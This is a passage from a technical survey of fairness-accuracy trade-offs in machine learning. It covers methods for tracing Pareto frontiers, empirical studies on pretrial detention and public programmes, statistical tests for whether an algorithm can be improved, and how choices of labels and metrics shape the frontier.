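These counts are weak evidence for Chebyshev scalarisation itself. The rival method's objective is a weighted sum, but it uses a different measure of unfairness, and Wei and Niethammer counted the surviving models using the measure their own networks had been optimising. Comparing against a weighted sum of the same two measures would have been a better test. Wei and Niethammer also found that many different weights gave nearly identical networks, and that many of the networks were dominated, probably because nobody can optimise a deep network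 exactly.

### A limit on disparity

Developers can also keep accuracy as the only goal and set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the disparity:

$$\max_f\ \mathrm{Acc}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Dis}(f)\le\varepsilon.$$

They then lower the limit step by step and collect the winning model at each one. In the bank's table, a limit of 18 points gives A, and limits of 10, 5, 4 and 2 give B, C, G and D. This method can find G despite the dent around it, but the spacing of the limits matters. A developer who tried 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 would find no model at 0, get B and C twice each, and miss G.

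Kamani, Forsati and colleagues object in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) that constrained training may return a model that is not Pareto optimal. An exact solution is always at least weakly Pareto optimal, because any model that was both fairer and more accurate would also meet the limit and would have been chosen instead. But developers rarely solve the problem exactly. The approval gap changes in jumps as single applicants cross from refusal to approval, so gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. Liu and Vicente therefore train on a smooth substitute from Zafar and colleagues, the covariance between people's group and the score the classifier gives them. When they trained models under a range of limits on this covariance, 70 to 80 per cent of the models were dominated. This supports Kamani and colleagues' objection, though developers can delete the dominated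 models afterwards.

### Following both gradients

The gradient of a quantity points in the direction in which it rises fastest as the parameters change, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. With two quantities to reduce, prediction loss and disparity, there are two gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Multi-gradient descent combines them using the weight that makes the combination as short as possible, and steps against the result:

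$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \lVert \alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2\rVert^2,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-s\,\bigl(\alpha^* g_1+(1-\alpha^*)g_2\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the size of the step. If the combination is not zero, a small enough step reduces both quantities. For example, if $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(0,1)$, then $\alpha^*=0.2$ and the combination is $(0.4,\,0.8)$. A step against it reduces loss and disparity at the same rate. Nobody has to choose $\alpha^*$, because it follows from the two gradients.

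The combined gradient shrinks to zero when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so any small step that improves one quantity worsens the other. A model at this point is called "Pareto stationary". If both quantities are convex functions of the parameters, the model is also at least weakly Pareto optimal. Otherwise, a better model may exist further away.

One descent gives only one model. Liu and Vicente's algorithm builds up a whole set:

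1. Start with a list of five random models.
2. Add slightly altered copies of each model to the list.
3. From every model, take a few multi-gradient steps, several times over. Each run estimates the gradients from different random batches of data, so the runs end in different places. Add the end points to the list.
4. Delete every dominated model and return to step 2. Stop when the list has more than 1,500 models or any path has had more than 1,000 steps.

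Liu and Vicente compared this algorithm with the constraint sweep on the Adult data, which records whether each of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They used logistic regressions without gender or race as inputs. The multi-gradient algorithm produced a more complete and more evenly spread frontier when the groups were defined by gender, but when they were defined by race, each method did better on some parts of the frontier.

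They then ran both methods on 40 training sets, 20 of them synthetic and 20 drawn from the Adult data. They pooled the resulting models and calculated the share of each method's models that remained non-dominated. The constraint sweep did slightly better on this measure, while the multi-gradient algorithm covered the frontier more evenly and needed less computing time per non-dominated model. Since all 20 real sets came from one source, the results may not hold for other data.

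The sweep was also tried on the ProPublica records, to reduce the gap between black and white defendants in how often the model wrongly marked people who did not reoffend as likely to. The substitute for this gap is not convex, and the sweep produced no reasonable frontier. The multi-gradient algorithm did produce one, but where the substitute showed no disparity, the model still wrongly marked 28 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23 per cent of white ones. A frontier for the substitute can therefore differ from the frontier for the disparity itself.

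Multi-gradient methods have a clearer advantage when there are many criteria. Kamani and colleagues treat the disparity between each pair of groups as a separate criterion, so five racial groups give ten disparities plus the prediction loss. A sweep over ten limits for each disparity would take ten billion training runs, whereas multi-gradient descent only has to combine more gradients. Kamani and colleagues' method uses gradients to bring a model to the frontier and then move it along the frontier towards a stated preference. They prove that the method converges to Pareto stationary points.

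### Thresholds on the predicted probability

All of these methods search within a family of models, whereas Wilms and Heitz allow every possible decision rule. They start from each applicant's probability $p$ of repaying, given everything the bank knows. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies one threshold to $p$ in each group. Usually the threshold $t$ is a minimum, so the bank approves everyone in the group whose probability is at least $t$.

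The proof is easiest to follow when fairness is measured by the gap in approval rates. Suppose that a rule approves some men who have a 40 per cent chance of repaying and refuses equally many who have a 60 per cent chance. If the bank approves the second group instead of the first, the gap stays the same but more borrowers repay. The bank can keep making such swaps until every man it approves is more likely to repay than every man it refuses, which makes the rule a threshold rule. Any other rule can be improved by a swap, so it cannot be on the frontier.

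The thresholds depend on how much the decision maker values each outcome. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, the decision maker's utility is 1 for a correct approval, −0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 for a refusal. Without regard to fairness, approval has positive expected utility if $p-0.5(1-p)>0$, where $p$ is the probability that approval is correct, so the threshold is one third in both groups. If the decision maker cares only about accuracy, the threshold is one half.

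Developers find the pairs of thresholds on the frontier by trying every pair on a fine grid and deleting those that other pairs dominate. Wilms and Heitz tried 1,000 thresholds per group, each as both a lower and an upper threshold, which makes four million rules. They need only the distribution of probabilities in each group to locate the frontier, but the bank still needs a good prediction for each applicant to deploy one of the rules.

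An upper threshold approves only people whose probability is below $t$. Such rules can be on the frontier when the same decision helps some people and harms others. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves patients who have a disease but causes severe side effects in those who do not. If the benefit counts as 1 and the harm as −1, a patient with probability $p$ of having the disease gains $2p-1$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. Disparity here is the difference between the groups' average gains.

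In their synthetic population, the rule that is best for the decision maker leaves group 1 with the larger average gain. One way to close the gap is to make group 1 worse off. At disparities below 0.18, the frontier consists mostly of rules with an upper threshold for group 1, which refuse treatment to the members most likely to have the disease, a practice other researchers call "cherry-picking". These rules are worth more to the decision maker than lower-threshold rules with the same disparity.

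This can happen when the metric is precision, as earlier work had found, but not when it is the approval rate, because an approval then counts the same whoever receives it.

The theorem holds under several conditions:

- The decision and the outcome each have only two possible values.
- If the decision maker knew the outcomes, it would approve exactly the people who succeed.
- The decision maker can set the rule for each group independently.
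- The same decision and outcome bring the same benefit or harm to everybody in a group.
- Disparity is a single score that depends only on the groups' average benefits.

The last condition rules out "equalised odds", which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates at the same time.

Wilms and Heitz compared their thresholds with Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient algorithm on the Adult data. They trained a logistic regression without gender on 5,000 people, then tried 100 thresholds for each gender on the other 40,222. Their frontier clearly dominated the multi-gradient one, but the comparison is uneven because the thresholds used gender and Liu and Vicente's models did not. Wilms and Heitz reply that knowing gender gives no advantage at the most accurate point, where the best threshold is one half for both genders, and that the multi-gradient model was still less accurate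 there. This is convincing for that end of the frontier, but access to gender may explain part of the lead elsewhere.

At an approval gap of 5 points, the multi-gradient model came close to using a lower threshold for women and a higher one for men, although it never had access to gender. It could do this because other attributes in the data are correlated with gender. Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal but expect other methods to behave the same way. If they are right, withholding gender from a model will not reliably prevent it from applying different standards to men and women.

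### Setting the trade-off after training

If the best rules are thresholds, developers can train a model once and choose the trade-off later by moving the thresholds. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* gives the example of a company that has to meet stricter fairness guidelines a few months after launching a large language model and can't afford to retrain it.

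The paper builds on FairBayes, a method by Zeng and colleagues (2024) for narrowing approval gaps. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the groups' shares of the population, FairBayes approves an applicant when

$$p>\tfrac12-\frac{t}{2\pi_0}\ \text{ in group 0},\qquad p>\tfrac12+\frac{t}{2\pi_1}\ \text{ in group 1}.$$

With groups of equal size and $t=0.1$, the thresholds are 40 and 60 per cent. The user sets the largest acceptable gap, and the algorithm finds the value of $t$ closest to zero that keeps the gap within that limit. If the user changes the limit, the algorithm only has to find a new $t$.

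*Fair Classification* also cites a proof by Woodworth and colleagues (2017) that adjusting a trained classifier cannot always achieve the best possible accuracy under equalised odds. This does not contradict Wilms and Heitz's theorem, which excludes equalised odds. Their theorem also concerns the true probabilities, but a real bank has only estimates, and applying thresholds to poor estimates can produce models far from the frontier.

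The paper's own method therefore changes how the model is trained. Suppose the bank starts with the fairest thresholds and then relaxes the limit. Decisions change only for applicants whose probability $p$ lies between the old threshold and the new one, and each change adds $|2p-1|$ to the expected number of correct predictions. The method trains the model's internal representation of applicants so that more of them lie close to the fairest classifier's boundary. The same relaxation can then recover more accuracy. In the paper's experiments, this method consistently beat adjusting thresholds alone and was competitive with methods that need retraining for each new setting.

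Taufiq and colleagues (2024) make the trade-off weight an input to a neural network, so that one network approximates the whole frontier and the user can change the weight at any time. However, earlier work on the technique found that such a network typically had to be about twice as wide to match networks each trained for a single trade-off weight.

### Reward models for language models

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to language models. Developers often train a language model on human preferences in two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then fine-tune the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving too far from the original model.

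Choi and colleagues put fairness constraints on the reward model. In one version, the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred can differ between demographic groups only within a set tolerance. During training, the weight on each constraint rises while the model violates it, so developers don't have to set the weights by hand. They set the tolerances and $\beta$, and vary them to obtain a frontier. Choi and colleagues prove that a frontier exists, but the proof does not establish how much accuracy developers would have to give up.

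They tested the method on three small language models using BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. The figures below are for ambiguous questions, where the text does not contain the answer and the model should say so. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A lower bias score is better.

| Language model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Bias before | Bias after |
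|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 63.91 | 63.20 | 14.73 | 6.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 42.14 | 46.55 | 11.91 | 9.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 58.97 | 59.18 | 11.44 | 9.11 |

Only Gemma lost any accuracy. On these two measures, the constrained versions of Phi-3 and Qwen dominate the originals, so neither required a trade-off. But the comparison is with the original language models, and without results from an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints.

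### Choosing a search method

Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, classifies the methods by when the decision maker states its preferences and by whether priorities guide the search. In a priori methods, the decision maker states its preferences before the search and the developers deliver one model, while in a posteriori methods it chooses after seeing a set of models. Champion calls guided searches "biased", meaning only that they aim for the model that fits a particular set of priorities.

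| | Preferences before the search | Preferences after the search |
|---|---|---|
| **Priorities guide the search** | Weighted sum with a fixed weight; one fixed limit on disparity | Constraint sweep; Chebyshev scalarisation with many weights |
| **Priorities do not guide the search** | Multi-gradient descent, then automatic selection of a model | Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient algorithm |

Champion argues that guided and unguided searches both reliably produce Pareto optimal models. Her main empirical evidence is Liu and Vicente's comparison, in which neither method dominated the other overall. The aim of finding Pareto optimal models therefore gives developers no reason to prefer either kind of search. She calls the choice "unforced", the philosopher Eric Winsberg's term for decisions in climate modelling where no option is objectively better. Developers who want to justify their choice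 must appeal to other values.

A guided search is the most efficient way to find a single model because it needs only one run, but an unguided search is more efficient for mapping a whole frontier. Unguided searches also give more precise control over the trade-off, since they tend to produce denser and more evenly spread frontiers, and they adapt more easily to new data. When Liu and Vicente fed the Adult data to their algorithm in batches of 2,000 people, it updated the existing frontier each time without starting again.

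The premise that both kinds of search are reliable is open to doubt. Most of the models from Liu and Vicente's constraint sweep were dominated, and the sweep failed completely on the non-convex problem. Champion acknowledges the failure in a footnote and accepts that the type of problem might favour one kind of search. In Wilms and Heitz's comparison, published after her article, a plain logistic regression with the same threshold for everybody was more accurate than the most accurate multi-gradient model, which is evidence against the reliability of the unguided search.

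Some choices within her categories are also forced. Weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarisation are both guided searches, but only Chebyshev scalarisation can find G. A bank that wants the whole frontier therefore has a reason to avoid weighted sums, whatever else it values. Champion's conclusion is more persuasive for convex problems, where the methods she compares perform similarly and differ mainly in how much computation they need and how much of the frontier they cover.

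Champion suggests that a decision maker with clear requirements seems justified in using an a priori method, in which preferences are stated before the search, while one that cannot state its preferences precisely will learn something useful from seeing a set of models. The bank's directors are between these two cases. They agree on a range of weights but not on an exact one, so they could ask the developers to search only that range.

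## How steep are measured frontiers, and how certain?

The bank's directors face a difficult choice because narrowing the approval gap lowers accuracy, and the loss per point grows along the frontier. Moving from A to B narrows the gap by eight points and lowers accuracy by one, while moving from C to D narrows it by three points and lowers accuracy by three. If a lender could close the whole gap at the A-to-B rate, most directors would probably choose the fairest model, and a set of models would leave them little to decide. Two studies, from 2017 and 2020, measured the loss of accuracy on real data and reached opposite conclusions.

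### A substantial cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the decision to detain or release defendants awaiting trial. They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained a logistic regression, without race as an input, to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared had to detain 30 per cent of defendants, the share that COMPAS, a risk tool, rated as medium or high risk. They measured each rule's performance by how much violent crime it prevented.

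The rule that prevents the most crime detains everybody above a single risk threshold. In Broward County, it would detain 39 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the shares would be 31 and 14 per cent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imposed three fairness requirements, one at a time, and found the best rule under each.

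| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release (%) | Estimated rise in violent crime (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17 | 9 |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend | 14 | 7 |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10 | 4 |

Out of 1,000 defendants, each rule detains 300. The rule that equalizes detention rates detains 51 people whom the single threshold would release, and releases 51 riskier people in their place.

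These figures are averages over 100 random splits into training and test sets, and the table gives no margins of error. They cover only the ends of each frontier, because the researchers compared models required to meet exact equality with models that had no fairness requirement. The outcome is a new arrest, which may reflect actual crime more accurately for one group than for the other.

### A negligible cost in four public programmes

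Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people. In an earlier project in Los Angeles, they had found that improving fairness reduced accuracy only slightly, and they wanted to know whether this held elsewhere.

| Programme | Predicted outcome | Places on the list | Share with the outcome (%) | Groups |
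|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 500 | 43 | Neighbourhood income |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school | 10,000 | 25 | Age relative to grade |
| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded | 1,000 | 24 | School poverty |

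They measured performance by precision, the share of people on the list who turned out to have the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, where a group's true positive rate is the share of its people in need who got onto the list.

The researchers trained many models on past data and used a later cohort to choose a model and set a separate threshold for each group. They then tested the result on a still later cohort, as an agency would have to do. Without separate thresholds, disparities ranged from 50 per cent in Johnson County, where white people had the higher true positive rate, to as much as 250 per cent in El Salvador. The thresholds reduced these disparities substantially, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

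None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. A high p-value does not rule out a loss of precision, especially with only five to ten test cohorts per programme. The size of the changes is better evidence, since one point of precision on a list of 500 means five people.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the units used. Suppose, with an invented base rate, that 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and that a court using the single threshold detains 300 people, including 100 of those 200. A 9 per cent rise in crime then means nine more crimes by people the court released. Precision among the detainees falls by three points, from 33.3 to 30.3 per cent, and accuracy falls by 1.8 points. The same change can therefore look large as a rise in crime and small as a loss of accuracy. The loss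 would still be larger than any that Rodolfa and colleagues found.

The fairness metrics differ too. If the groups reoffend at different rates, even a perfect predictor would lose accuracy by equalising detention rates, just as a perfect lender would by equalising approval rates for groups that repay at different rates. A perfect predictor already has equal true positive rates, so requiring them would not reduce its accuracy. This explains only part of the difference, because a perfect predictor would also have equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend, yet Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that requiring those would raise violent crime by 7 per cent.

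Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists keep the loss of accuracy small, which is plausible but has little support in their own data. The Broward County rules detain 30 per cent of defendants, while the list in El Salvador has room for about 3 per cent of the students in a yearly cohort. Near the top of a ranking, many of the people just above and just below the threshold are in need, so a small shift in the thresholds can move enough places between groups without giving many to people who are not in need. Further down, equalising the rates may require larger shifts. But when they varied the length of the Johnson County list, precision was essentially the same with and without the fairness adjustment at every length they tried.

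They also expect a larger loss of accuracy where a model predicts much worse for one group than for another. The programme then has to go further down that group's ranking to reach the same share of people in need, so it fills more places with people who do not need help.

The measured trade-off also depends on the baseline. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared each fair rule with the best rule for their risk scores, so any requirement that changes the rule must make it perform worse. Rodolfa and colleagues started from models that had done well on past data, which are not necessarily the best for a new cohort, so changing their thresholds can improve or worsen performance. In an initial test on the Johnson County data, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points across models, so some models became more precise.

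### Why the price rises

A small reduction in disparity can lower accuracy very little, even when full equality would lower it a lot. Suppose a court starts with one risk threshold for everybody, then detains one more person from one group and releases one from the other. Both people are close to the threshold and have nearly the same risk, so the swap barely changes accuracy. As the swaps continue, the two groups' thresholds move apart, and each swap lowers accuracy more because it exchanges people whose risks differ more.

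Suppose that people are spread evenly over the risk levels near the threshold. After $n$ swaps, the thresholds are a distance $d$ apart, and the average swap has cost $d/2$. Since $d$ grows in proportion to $n$,

$$\text{total cost}\approx \frac{n\,d}{2}\ \propto\ n^2.$$

Halving the gap in detention rates takes half the swaps, and so costs only about a quarter as much as closing it.

The Broward County figures fit this only loosely. Equal detention rates require 1.7 times as many swaps as equal rates among people with similar records, and the rise in violent crime is 2.25 times as large. The rise grows faster than the number of swaps, but more slowly than its square, which would make it 2.9 times as large. The comparison is rough because the two requirements also differ in which people they swap. A court that saw only the two ends of the frontier would miss the option of halving the gap.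 If the curve lies between a straight line and a square, halving the gap would raise violent crime by between 2 and 4.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for closing it.

### Group-balanced and group-skewed inputs

The shape of the frontier also depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed, as Liang and colleagues define the terms. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best algorithms.

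Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the difference. Each pair of numbers gives the error rates for Red and Blue patients in per cent.

| Inputs | Best algorithm for Red | Best algorithm for Blue | Algorithm with the smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced | 10 and 30 | 30 and 15 | 18 and 18 |
| Group-skewed | 10 and 30 | 14 and 22 | 30 and 30 |

With group-balanced inputs, the frontier runs from Red's best algorithm to Blue's best. Red has the lower error at the first and the higher error at the second, so the errors are equal somewhere in between. Any move along the frontier lowers one group's error and raises the other's. If the groups are the same size, equalising the errors does not raise this hospital's average error, which is 18 per cent at that point, compared with 20 under Red's best algorithm and 22.5 under Blue's.

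With group-skewed inputs, Red has the lower error even when the hospital minimises Blue's error. The frontier extends beyond that point, and closing the remaining gap of eight percentage points along this extra stretch raises the average error from 18 to 30 per cent.

Balance does not guarantee a low price in general, because one group may still lose a great deal.

Liang and colleagues also identify a common case of skewed inputs, in which group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known. The same algorithm is then best for both groups, so any reduction in the difference between their errors makes predictions worse for at least one group and better for neither. Broward County may come close to this case, because adding race did not improve Corbett-Davies and colleagues' risk model. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Liang and colleagues' result does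 not cover decisions constrained by a fixed number of places in jail.

Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets. One was group-skewed, and in the other, each group's best algorithm gave both groups the same error. Because these results differ so much, a hospital that has not measured its own trade-off has little basis for assuming it is steep or flat.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

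More recent work has not found a typical loss of accuracy for a given gain in fairness either. The language models that Choi and colleagues tested in 2026 lost little or no accuracy as they became less biased, while *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) reports a systematic trade-off for credit scorecards, which lenders use to turn a borrower's characteristics into points. For one input, mortgage status, the study compared the gain in predictive performance with the loss of fairness. The ratio of gain to loss fell below 1 after allowing for estimation error at the 99 per cent confidence level, so there was no longer high confidence that the gain was larger than the loss.

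A measured frontier may also lie far from the best possible one because the developers trained their models badly. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best possible frontier without training a fair classifier. A soft label is the probability that a person has the outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of repaying. The method needs only these probabilities and each person's group:

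1. Split the people into two sets and choose a weight on fairness.
2. Use the first set to calculate the threshold for each group at that weight. The best thresholds have a known formula, similar to the one in FairBayes.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second set and add up the expected mistakes. An applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying adds 0.3 of a mistake if the bank approves the loan and 0.7 if it refuses. The approval rates in this set also give the disparity.
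4. Change the weight and repeat to trace the curve.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, the Adult income data and CIFAR-10H, a set of images that many people labelled. They compared it with four other ways of finding a frontier, averaging over five runs. Their curve had lower error than three of them and varied least between runs. The fourth, MIFPO, often had even lower error when the fairness requirement was equal approval rates, but it solves a substitute problem whose solution may not be the true optimum. With no fairness requirement, several of the other methods still had higher error than the estimated minimum, which suggests that part of their error comes from training.

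The estimate depends on how accurate the probabilities are. The proofs assume that they are exact, but for the Adult data they came from a logistic regression. If the model that produces the probabilities is overconfident, the method will underestimate the expected mistakes and set a standard that no classifier can reach.

The proofs also cover one weight at a time. They extend to a grid of weights fixed in advance, but not yet to the search that Sharma and colleagues use, which picks each new weight from earlier results. Even for a single weight, the second set must contain about 860,000 people for their theorem to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that the estimated error is within one point of the truth. The guarantee allows for the worst case, so far fewer people may be enough in practice.

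### How large a test set has to be

Developers who only want to compare two finished models need less data. In the bank's table, B dominates E, with a lead of one point in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 10 per cent of applicants. In a test set of 1,000, that is 100 people, of whom B classifies 55 correctly and E 45. The difference of ten could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is also about ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to 3 points, so E may be more accurate in the population.

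If $q$ is the share of applicants on whom the models disagree, the interval excludes zero for a one-point lead when the test set has at least about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.01}\right)^2 q$$

people. With $q=0.1$, that is about 3,840. Even then, a true lead of one point would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured lead is as likely to fall below one point as above it. To detect the lead 80 per cent of the time, the developers need about 7,800 people.

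Differences in disparity are harder to detect, because the developers have to estimate an approval rate for each group. The following sample sizes assume that the models disagree on 10 per cent of the people in each group.

| Difference between the models | Two equal groups | One group is 10% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One point of accuracy | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| One point of approval gap | 15,400 | 42,700 |

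B's gap is two points smaller than E's, and detecting a two-point difference takes a quarter as many people as detecting a one-point difference. With groups of equal size, about 3,840 people would again be enough.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues had 3,377 defendants in all, with about 1,000 in each test set. Repeating the split 100 times averages out the chance effects of any one split, but it adds no new defendants.

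Data on small groups can also mislead developers when they choose models. Rodolfa and colleagues tried picking the best model separately for each group. In Johnson County, where Hispanic people made up about 11 per cent of each cohort, this closed the gap between Hispanic and white people less reliably than using a single model. They suspected they had picked models that happened to look good on a few people. When they resampled the data so that more than 20 per cent were Hispanic, the disadvantage disappeared.

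The same kind of luck affects frontiers. Suppose the developers train 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 85 per cent, and test each on a different set of 1,000 applicants. The best will appear to have an accuracy of about 88 per cent. A frontier is built from the best scores, so it tends to include models that scored well by luck. Testing all the models on the same applicants usually reduces the problem but does not remove it. The bank should therefore retest the models on its frontier on applicants whose data was not used to select them.

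### Testing whether an algorithm can be improved

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, build this precaution into a formal test. An analyst wants to know whether some permitted alternative is more accurate for both groups than the current algorithm and has a smaller disparity. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Split the data at random, for example into halves.
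2. Search for a promising alternative on one half, using any suitable method.
3. On the other half, test whether the alternative is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. All three differences must be statistically significant. To see how much each could vary by chance, redraw people from this half many times, with replacement.
4. Repeat the procedure with new splits and take the median p-value.
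5. Conclude that the current algorithm can be improved if the median is below half the chosen significance level, so below 0.025 for a 5 per cent test.

An analyst can keep splitting the data until one split gives the desired answer. Auerbach and colleagues prove that reporting the median across splits makes a false finding obtained this way less likely than reporting a single split does.

The analyst can also require a minimum improvement, such as a disparity at least 20 per cent smaller with no loss of accuracy for either group. This is useful in US discrimination cases, where some courts consider whether a disparity is large enough to matter.

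Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to select patients for an intensive care programme. They concluded that the hospital could make the algorithm both fairer and more accurate. The hospital could greatly reduce disparity without losing any accuracy, but they could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without making the algorithm less fair.

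A positive result is strong evidence that the current algorithm is not on the frontier, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it is, because the search may have missed a better algorithm or the sample may have been too small to confirm one. A small sample therefore favours the employer if a job applicant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### Confidence bands for the whole frontier

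Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the entire frontier that Liang and colleagues defined. They allow randomised algorithms, so the possible pairs of group errors form a convex set, with no dents like the one around G. For any pair of weights on the two groups' errors, the smallest weighted sum that an algorithm can achieve defines a straight line that touches the edge of the set. The lines for all possible weights, including negative ones, enclose the set exactly.

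Liu and Molinari's method first estimates the expected loss from approving or refusing each kind of person, then uses the results to estimate the minimum for every pair of weights. They prove that in large samples the errors in these estimates jointly follow a normal distribution across all the weights. An analyst can therefore put a single margin of error around the whole boundary, which is less likely to miss the true boundary somewhere than separate margins at many points.

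The same description can be used to test a single algorithm. An algorithm on the boundary of the set reaches the minimum weighted error for at least one pair of weights, so one that exceeds the minimum at every pair must be inside the set. In the group-balanced hospital, an algorithm with error rates of 20 per cent for both groups exceeds the minimum at every pair, so it cannot be on the frontier. With real data, the analyst has to check whether the smallest gap is larger than chance would explain. Liu and Molinari also estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier, with a margin of error.

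A map of the whole frontier can be used to answer more questions than Auerbach and colleagues' test, but it needs stronger assumptions. Auerbach and colleagues point out that such a map does not allow for limits on the total number of people selected, which their test can handle. The map would therefore not suit the 30 per cent detention rate in Broward County or the 500 places in Johnson County.

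Both methods require the outcome for everyone in the sample, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends the approach to this situation. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the bank chose its borrowers, the data are compatible with a range of frontiers, which the paper derives for certain ways of measuring loss. If the bank's current rule lies off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes, the paper shows how to construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under all of them.

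Two further assumptions make it possible to recover a single frontier. The bank's past decisions must have depended only on information in the data, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of both approval and refusal. A bank that has always refused everyone below a fixed credit score violates the second assumption. More records of the same kind would not help, because none would show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

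## Which value judgments are made before the frontier is drawn?

A bank that has always refused people with low credit scores does not know whether they would have repaid. Before its developers can measure any model's accuracy, they have to decide how to treat those applicants. For example, they might leave the applicants out or record them all as defaulters. The directors who later compare models B and C may never hear about this choice. The developers also choose how to measure performance and fairness, which groups to compare, which models and data to use, and whether to consider options besides approving or refusing a loan. Each of these choices can change which models are non-dominated.

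### The outcome predicted

Accuracy is measured against recorded outcomes, called labels. If the records are wrong more often for one group than for another, the data have label bias. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, give the example of US lenders who refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model trained on these records will repeat the mistake. Testing will not reveal it, because the test records contain the same mistake, so the model's wrong predictions are scored as correct.

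In a conference draft, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) points out that courts want to predict who will commit another crime, but their data record who was arrested again. He cites a meta-analysis which found that police are consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Some criminologists think that arrest is more than twice as likely for Black suspects, while others put the gap at between 9 and 22 per cent.

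An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect a frontier. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 40 people in each group would reoffend if released. The police would arrest 20 of the 40 in the first group and 30 of the 40 in the second, and nobody else. One model flags exactly the people who would be arrested, and another flags exactly the people who would reoffend.

| Model | Accuracy against arrests (%) | Accuracy against reoffending (%) | Gap in flagging rates (points) |
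|---|---|---|---|
| Flags future arrests | 100 | 85 | 10 |
| Flags future reoffending | 85 | 100 | 0 |

Both models are on the frontier when measured against arrests, and closing the gap seems to lower accuracy by 15 points. But the second model dominates the first when reoffending is the measure, so there is no trade-off between them.

No court could fill in the third column from its own records, because nobody records crimes that go undetected. Developers who want to correct for the bias have to assume how it entered the data. The survey *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes how Blum and Stangl did this and found that, under certain assumptions about the bias, fairness constraints can make decisions more accurate. But if the assumptions are wrong, the constraints may not help, and Cofone accepts that a fairness adjustment can correct too much or too little.

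Choosing a better label can also mean having less data. An employer that wants to predict success in one job may have few past hires to learn from. It could use records of everyone it has ever hired, but those records are less informative about that job. A frontier based on the larger dataset would have narrower margins of error but would be less relevant to the job.

### The performance measure

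Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and B dominates E partly because it makes fewer of them. Suppose that out of every 100 applicants, B makes 6 bad loans and refuses 9 people who would have repaid, for a total of 15 mistakes. E makes 3 bad loans and refuses 13 people who would have repaid, for a total of 16. If a bad loan costs the bank six times as much as a mistaken refusal, B's mistakes cost 45 units and E's cost 31. B still has the smaller approval gap, but it no longer dominates E.

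The choice of accuracy metric can also change the frontier on real data. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, switching from the C-index, which scores rankings, to the Brier score, which scores probabilities, reduced the number of settings on the FLCHAIN frontier from three of nine to one. On ROSSI, a dataset of 432 people that records rearrests, the same switch increased the number from two of eight to six. On WHAS, which records deaths among 481 patients, the same five of eight settings were on both frontiers.

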